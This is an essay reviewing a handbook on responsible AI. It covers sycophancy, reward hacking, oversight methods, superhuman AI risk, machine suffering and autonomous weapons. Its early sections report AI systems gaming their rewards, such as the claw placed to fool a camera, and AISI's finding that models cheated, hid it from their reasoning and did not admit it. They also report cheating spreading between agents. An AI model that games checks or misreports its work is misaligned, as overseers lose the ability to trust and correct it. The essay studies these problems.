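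In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that this had weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. Tallinn and Ngo had warned against treating likes and clicks as approval, and wanted users to judge whether the AI had followed its instructions. But a company that collects ratings from millions of people will find it hard to separate that judgement from how much they enjoyed the answer.

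Tallinn and Ngo also expected human evaluation to fail eventually. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to grasp it. It could earn its reward by fooling the person, which was easier than doing the task. Supervisors can punish the tricks they notice, but the AI still has an incentive to use others. Tallinn and Ngo expected undetectable tricks to multiply as AI surpassed human abilities.

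### Can AI supervise AI?

The handbook proposes using AI to help supervise AI agents, and discusses several methods. One is to train a reward model to imitate human judgements, so that it can score far more behaviour than people have time to watch. In early experiments, this made it possible to train AI with only a little human feedback. But when people stopped adding new judgements, the AI in training learned bad behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

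Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network reaches its decisions. Tallinn and Ngo hoped that AI would one day explain its reasons and intentions honestly, so that developers could penalise a bad motive behind good behaviour. They admitted that existing techniques were far from detecting deception. AISI's results show why a model's own account is no substitute for interpretability research. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

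Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AIs argue for opposite conclusions and a human decides which is more convincing. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method depends on the debaters finding the flaws in a deceptive argument and on the human judging accusations of deception correctly. Tallinn and Ngo called for more testing. None of the recent results on cheating bears directly on whether debate works.

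They also expected some supervision to arise on its own, as when self-driving cars notice another car swerving. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that bad behaviour can spread between agents instead. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. So a supervisor that catches a cheat also needs to keep other agents from seeing it.

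AI can help supervise AI agents. AISI used a language model to search records of its tests for cheating, and staff also review records by hand. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as minimum estimates because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on human inspectors or AI judges. This makes the count more reliable but reveals less about other loopholes.

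Developers may also want AI to do some of the research on these problems. This is safest for failures they can measure, because they can see whether a method worked. AISI warns that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, and gives AI safety research as an example. An agent might report that it made a model more honest when it had only taught the model to pass the honesty test. If AI judged research proposals, its judgments would be even harder to verify, because a proposal has no results to check.

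### Why developers might cooperate

Tallinn and Ngo end by arguing for cooperation. Developers compete over capabilities, but a badly misaligned AI could harm everyone, including its maker's rivals. Companies could therefore share data that helps mainly with safety. A self-driving car company, for example, could share only the small part of its driving data that covers crashes and times when a human had to take over. Researchers who study present harms could work with those who study future ones. Developers could also slow their work on capabilities to give alignment research more time, though this would take trust or strong enforcement.

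In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated by testing each other's public models for signs of misalignment and publishing the results. Sharing tests lets developers train their models on them, a drawback that Tallinn and Ngo did not discuss. Gray Swan publishes its scores but keeps its test questions private for this reason.

They praised OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, which limited what investors could earn, as a way for a developer to make itself trustworthy through a binding commitment. OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares in 2025. A commitment that a company can drop when it needs more capital gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

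### One user's choice and a thousand choices

Alignment always means alignment with somebody. A developer wants an AI to obey its user within the terms of service, while a government wants it to do so within the law. Tallinn and Ngo leave it to politics to decide whom an AI should be aligned with. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) shows that this decision can change what an AI should do even when everyone agrees on what is valuable.

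The philosopher Thoma uses the term "moral proxy" for an artificial agent that makes decisions on behalf of a human or a group. The moral proxy problem is that people often do not know whose proxy an agent is. A self-driving car, for example, might act for its owner, or for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of cars at once.

In Thoma's main example, an AI has to send a rescue team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral agent considers only the average result, so it chooses the second accident, where the team saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They can value every life equally and still want to avoid saving nobody.

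Now suppose a designer must set one policy for 100 independent choices of this kind. The cautious policy saves 100 people. The risky one saves 150 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that caution would be unreasonable here.

She also offers a version in which the chance of saving three is only 34%. The average is then 1.02, barely above the certain option, and many more choices are necessary before the risky policy becomes a safe bet:

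| Number of independent choices | Chance of saving fewer people with the risky policy, if it succeeds 50% of the time | The same chance, if it succeeds 34% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 33% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 8% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | less than 0.001% |

A regulator responsible for a thousand rescues could therefore still have a reason for caution in the 34% case. Thoma's argument applies only when there are enough choices for the size of the advantage, and when those choices are independent. Copies of the same program are likely to share some faults. If a single fault decided whether all 100 rescues succeeded or failed together, the designer would face a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, which is the original gamble on a larger scale.

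Her second example involves a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes 200. Thoma thinks many people would stay in a single case, to avoid any risk of killing two people. This example is less convincing than the rescue example, because staying triples the chance that somebody dies, and a cautious driver might well change lanes.

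Developers usually train an agent to achieve the highest average score on some measure of success. This makes the agent risk-neutral, and Thoma argues that by making it so, developers have tacitly taken the designer's side. (Franklin's review of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* reverses her point about individuals.) An agent that acted for its user would need adjustable risk settings or the most cautious attitude to risk that a reasonable person might hold.

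One reader of a shorter version of the handbook chapter, which Thoma published with the London School of Economics in 2021, objected that the individual's point of view may not determine what to do. If a person may reasonably choose either accident, a programmer who imitates human judgement does not know which to pick. The chapter's two proposals partly answer this objection, since the user could choose a setting or the programmer could default to caution. But the default would apply a rule that many users do not share.

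Thoma sees drawbacks to both approaches. Designers who follow individual users accept more deaths overall, while those who follow the averages impose one attitude to risk on people who used to decide for themselves. Those people may then have to live with a choice they would not have made.

She concludes that this makes it harder to defend the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what an AI does. If cars copy their owners' caution, it seems unfair to blame the designer for the higher death toll. If they instead follow the designer's averages, it seems unfair to blame an owner whose car saved nobody when it could have saved one person for certain. Her argument is stronger for blame than for compensation, because under the strict liability that Wendehorst favours for dangerous devices, a company can owe victims money without having done anything wrong.

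### A safe care robot and an ethical one

In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn proposes that whose values a machine follows should depend on where it is used. A household robot that affects only its user could follow that user's values, but a self-driving car puts other people at risk, so the law should govern its behaviour.

Misselhorn uses care for the elderly to show that ethics involves more than safety. A care robot has to decide how insistently to remind users to take their medicine, and how long to wait before calling relatives if they have not moved. A robot designed only for safety would avoid every health risk, even if that meant watching users constantly, whereas an ethical one would also give weight to their privacy and independence. Misselhorn proposes software that learns from each user how much health, privacy and independence matter to them. She would offer it only to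 people who can still make basic decisions about their lives, and she thinks nobody should have to accept care from a robot.

Thoma's problem arises here too. If thousands of users chose privacy, some would lie undiscovered after a fall, and a health authority looking at the totals might want stricter monitoring. Misselhorn's first guideline for moral machines, that they should promote human autonomy, supports letting users choose. Her second is that machines should not make decisions about human life and death, which would rule out Thoma's rescue coordinator. This second guideline is harder to apply to a care robot, since waiting another hour before calling for help can also be fatal.

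Her third guideline requires humans to take responsibility "in a substantial sense", and she doubts that having a person monitor the machine achieves this. People may not be able to pay attention for hours and then step in within seconds. They may also depend on the machine for their information. A carer who sees a patient only through the robot's sensors has little basis for questioning its decision, just as the person rewarding the robotic claw could not see past it to the ball.

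## What does the handbook say about superhuman AI, machine suffering and weapons?

Tallinn and Ngo's chapter is the only one of the 28 that is entirely about highly capable AI. Parts of four others discuss such AI or the catastrophes it might cause: Risse's on democracy, Schmidt and Voeneky's on regulation, Thomas Metzinger's on global policy and Ebrahim Afsah's on national security. Together, Tallinn and Ngo's chapter and these passages probably fill less than a tenth of the book. The editors don't mention superintelligence or existential risk in their summaries of the other 23 chapters. Readers who rely on the editors' introduction may miss some of the relevant passages. For example, the summary at the head of Afsah's chapter lists a future superintelligence among the new risks of AI, but the editors' summary omits it.

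### Can a deposit prevent extinction?

Schmidt and Voeneky use "superhuman AI" for AI that exceeds human intelligence and might escape human control. Some systems already improve by trial and error without human help, so they think an AI might one day design a better AI, which could then design a better one. They cite scholars who fear that this could end in human extinction, and experts who expect superhuman AI by 2050. They call superhuman AI a "low probability, high impact scenario" that states should not ignore when they write rules for AI. More than 50 states had accepted the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, issued in 2019, but those principles do not mention this scenario.

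Afsah (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security*, agrees that the danger is real but considers it remote. People could either build safe AI or refrain from building dangerous AI, but he thinks competition between states and companies rules out the second option. He also shares the legal scholar Ryan Calo's worry that remote risks distract lawmakers from AI already in use. The EU's AI Act of 2024 counts against this worry, because it covers hiring software and also makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess "systemic" risks.

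In Schmidt and Voeneky's economic model, companies ignore losses beyond the point of bankruptcy, which explains why a company might build superhuman AI anyway. Schmidt and Voeneky expect any company to pursue it because the gains would be immense.

They hope that regulation will help, but their own scheme is badly suited to this risk. A company would pay its deposit before a product enters the market, and research and development would be explicitly exempt. The company would therefore owe no deposit if a superhuman AI escaped from the laboratory that trained it, or if the company used the AI internally and never sold it.

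The size of the deposit would be arbitrary too. The formula multiplies the probability of a disaster by the loss. If the experts valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, extinction would cost $8 quadrillion. At a probability of one in a million, the deposit would be $8 billion, which a large technology company could pay. At one in 10,000, it would be $800 billion, which would amount to a ban. Nobody has the data to choose between these estimates. The money could not compensate anyone after an extinction, so the deposit could work only as a deterrent.

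The scheme also lets each country decide how much risk to accept. That makes sense for self-driving cars, which an ageing society might need more than others do. But a country that tolerated a risk of extinction would impose it on everyone else. Schmidt and Voeneky suggest an international treaty, which would solve this problem only if the countries that develop the most powerful AI joined.

They also suggest that the draft AI Act's requirement of human oversight could be read as prohibiting any attempt to develop superhuman AI. This reading is strained because the requirement concerned the design of high-risk products. The final Act exempts research and testing before a product goes to market. But its rules for general-purpose models can apply before training ends, because a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross a set threshold of computing power.

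### Fifteen recommendations

Metzinger, a philosopher of mind, served on the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. His chapter sets out five problem areas and makes 15 recommendations, mainly to the EU.

| Problem | What Metzinger wants the EU to do |
|---|---|
| A race to the bottom in safety standards | Write an AI charter and work towards a global one |
| An AI arms race | Ban research on offensive autonomous weapons and seek international agreements |
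| Artificial consciousness | Ban research that aims at it or risks it, and fund research on consciousness and suffering |
| Damage to social cohesion | Share the gains from AI fairly, study a basic income and retrain threatened workers |
| Weak research ethics | Write a code of conduct for researchers and train specialists in AI ethics |

His last recommendation is that the EU develop institutions that can respond faster to new technology, because he thinks government reacts too slowly. He blames much of the delay on lobbying by technology companies in Brussels. He mentions a proposal by Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach for a committee that would coordinate the many efforts to govern AI and give early warning of problems.

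Metzinger puts global standards first because he thinks they have the smallest chance of success. Companies could move their research to countries with lax rules, much as they move profits to tax havens. He fears that autonomous weapons will react faster and faster until giving up human control seems rational to both sides. He admits it would be dishonest to assume that most of his 15 goals are achievable in time, and singles out seven, including the global charter and the bans on weapons research and artificial consciousness. He offers them as a way to organise the debate.

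The EU has since gone further than a charter by adopting a binding law, the AI Act, but the Act does not apply to military AI. Since 2021, the EU's defence fund has excluded most lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control from funding, but this does not stop member states from developing them.

In 2026, the heads of leading AI companies asked for some of the restraint that Metzinger thought unlikely. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. According to the Axios report *AI leaders beg*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed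 that governments should be able to block risky training, and that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

Unlike Schmidt and Voeneky's scheme, Amodei's plan would apply during development. It also fits their account of companies' incentives, since he wants a law that would bind his rivals too. But he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

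### From an incalculable risk to a ban

Metzinger's most unusual recommendation is a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at or knowingly risks synthetic phenomenology, meaning conscious experience in an artificial system. He argues that nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk that an AI will suffer. If one did, people might make vast numbers of copies of it, and the total suffering could be enormous. He considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size. His longer paper on the same proposal, *Artificial suffering* (2021), allows for new findings to end the ban early or extend it beyond 2050.

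That paper sets four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself, and be able to register something as bad for itself. It must also be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences the pain as its own.

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, argues that Metzinger makes a category error, like calling the number two blue, when he assigns a property of living beings to imaginary machines. This objection is weak because Metzinger needs only the possibility that a future machine could suffer, just as engineers routinely ask whether an unbuilt bridge might collapse. Krzanowski also takes Metzinger to believe that every conscious system suffers, although the four conditions allow for some that do not.

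Krzanowski is more persuasive when he says that ignorance should lead to careful research rather than a ban. He adds that nobody wants to stop other AI research that might threaten humanity, but this was already untrue, because the Future of Life Institute had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Metzinger still has to explain, though, why ignorance justifies a ban in this case. He points to the possible scale of the suffering, but a risk nobody can calculate might also be tiny.

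The ban would also be hard to apply. Metzinger wants the EU to fund computational models of consciousness but ban research that might create it, and a laboratory might not know when its work had moved from modelling consciousness to creating it. Krzanowski mentions that a ban could drive the research underground or into the military. This objection is somewhat stronger because Metzinger himself fears a race to the bottom.

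Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, offers a better argument for caution, though he does not answer Krzanowski. He cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that people should take even a risk well below 0.1% into account, and that the chance of some AI being conscious by 2030 is much higher than that. He thus gives the risk a rough minimum instead of calling it incalculable. The argument supports precautions, but not necessarily a ban, and Metzinger does not repeat his demand for one in the article.

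His most immediate concern in 2025 was "social hallucinations", in which many people wrongly believe that AI systems are conscious. He suggests forbidding language models to call themselves "I". He also warns that an AI might try to further its goals by convincing people that it is conscious.

Both of Metzinger's concerns appear in a dispute over Anthropic's protections for its models. In October 2026, the company banned users from "sustained and needless" cruelty towards them, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. The rule covers only extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, denies that AI systems are conscious. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot, because models trained to think that their welfare matters would be very hard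 to control. His argument resembles Metzinger's warning about AI that claims to be conscious. But by the standard of Metzinger's handbook chapter, Anthropic's rule does too little, because it restricts users while the company continues to build systems without being sure that they cannot suffer.

### Answers without explanations

Even AI that is neither conscious nor superhuman can create what Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", the reliance on systems that work for unknown reasons. Doctors used aspirin for almost a century before anyone explained how it worked, and machine learning produces unexplained answers in many more fields. In *Intellectual Debt*, an earlier version of his chapter, Zittrain (2019) compares these answers to those of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, except that they seem to be consistently right.

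One danger is that nobody can predict when the system will fail. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people could not see the difference, and Google's image software identified the altered version as guacamole with complete confidence. A system that gives the right answer thousands of times may still have weaknesses that an attacker can find.

Systems can also interact badly. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%. A book that started at $50 would have passed $1.7 million after 44 rounds, and the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book on sale for that much. Each program followed a sensible rule, and neither used machine learning. Zittrain expects thousands of learning systems to be much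 less predictable.

Zittrain also worries that companies will be satisfied with answers that work, and that public funding will follow them, leaving fewer scientists to look for explanations. He would accept intellectual debt where little is at stake, as with a computer-generated pizza recipe, but wants society to keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers. He would require companies whose systems reach a certain level of public use to deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents for regulators and publish a summary of their training data, which gives outside researchers much less than he wanted.

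### Are autonomous weapons worse than other weapons?

Armed forces are especially unlikely to open their systems to outsiders. The legal scholar Dustin Lewis describes a possible "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technology that is already hard to understand. This matters most for autonomous weapons, which, once programmed, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) examines three arguments that such weapons are uniquely wrong and finds none decisive.

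The first argument is that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Nobody can foresee everything such a weapon will do, so it seems unfair to blame its programmer or manufacturer when it kills the wrong person. Leveringhaus replies that the people who deploy it know it is unpredictable and are responsible for taking that risk. States can also pay for the harm, even when a soldier acted on his own. The United States compensated Afghan families after an American sergeant left his base without permission and shot civilians, though this does not establish a duty to pay. Schmidt and Voeneky think gaps in international law might allow a state to avoid paying for civilians killed by an autonomous weapon. They support a ban but do not expect the relevant states to agree on one, so they would require a deposit for these weapons in the meantime.

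Other critics say that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. Leveringhaus argues that if it does, so do many accepted forms of killing. He points out that a human decides to send the weapon against enemy soldiers, and the machine chooses only which of them to attack. An artillery shell also kills whichever soldiers happen to be nearby, and during the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on people they never saw.

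The third argument, which is his own, is that something is lost when nobody can change the decision to kill. A human soldier can refuse to fire out of pity or mercy, even at a legitimate target, whereas an autonomous weapon carries out its program. But he accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh this loss, because enemy soldiers have no right to mercy.

He finds three practical problems more serious. Autonomous weapons could make it easier for states to attack in secret. Like landmines, they might remain dangerous after a war, for example if nobody could regain control of an autonomous submarine. Above all, they are unpredictable. A robot tank might run over a civilian on its way to a legitimate target, and a submarine might mistake a refugee boat for an enemy vessel. He concludes that using such weapons is reckless except in a few settings, such as very remote areas. This objection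 applies even to weapons that attack only tanks or radar stations, but it is less permanent than an argument from dignity because better engineering and testing could weaken it.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise sees unpredictability as the main ethical problem. He argues that the law requires commanders to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well, so they may not use one they cannot reliably understand in the situation at hand. He also thinks records of an AI system's decisions could make it easier to hold a commander to account.

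### Does existing law cover military AI?

Lewis turns this need for understanding into a list of conditions, which he applies to all uses of AI in war, including decisions about whom to detain and where to send aid. Humans must remain responsible for applying the law. Before using a system, they must understand how it will perform in the particular circumstances, work out which rules apply and check that the use would be legal. They must set limits and adjust them if circumstances change. Afterwards they must assess what happened, decide whether anyone broke the law and make sure the state answers for any violation. If any of these conditions is not met, he argues, the state may be unable to comply with international law.

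He does not say how much understanding is enough. A commander might know from tests that a system identifies tanks correctly 99% of the time without knowing why it fails the other 1%. That may count as understanding its performance, but she would not know whether today's fog or an unfamiliar vehicle makes a mistake more likely. Zittrain's intellectual debt could therefore become a legal problem in war.

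Lewis's further conditions require that outsiders, such as judges and other governments, be able to discover that a state used AI and attribute the results to it. Military secrecy makes these conditions the hardest to meet.

Afsah is more confident in existing law. On cyber warfare, he cites the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who recalls that submarines also prompted calls for new rules after they were introduced in the First World War, but states eventually just confirmed that submarines had to obey the existing ones. Afsah finds no general legal duty for a human to approve each use of lethal force, and does not consider autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to check whether new weapons comply with international law, and he says they must repeat this check as an AI weapon develops.

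That safeguard is limited because each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. Even when the law covers a weapon, outsiders may have no way to learn whether the state has complied. The United States has also not joined the 1977 agreement, although it reviews weapons under its own policy.

States have mostly responded with voluntary commitments. HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025) attributes states' guiding principles to the lack of a dedicated legal framework and to doubts about how existing law applies. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva before the handbook appeared, and Lewis already described a deadlock over whether new law was needed. The later *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* describes multilateral arms control as stalled after years of discussion.

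Lewis thought that enough states might support reform to pursue it outside the Geneva talks, where decisions require consensus. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that set up additional consultations in New York, and Russia was one of three that voted against it. The Geneva group received a mandate in 2023 to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference due in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and governments will still have to negotiate and ratify one even if the group completes its task.
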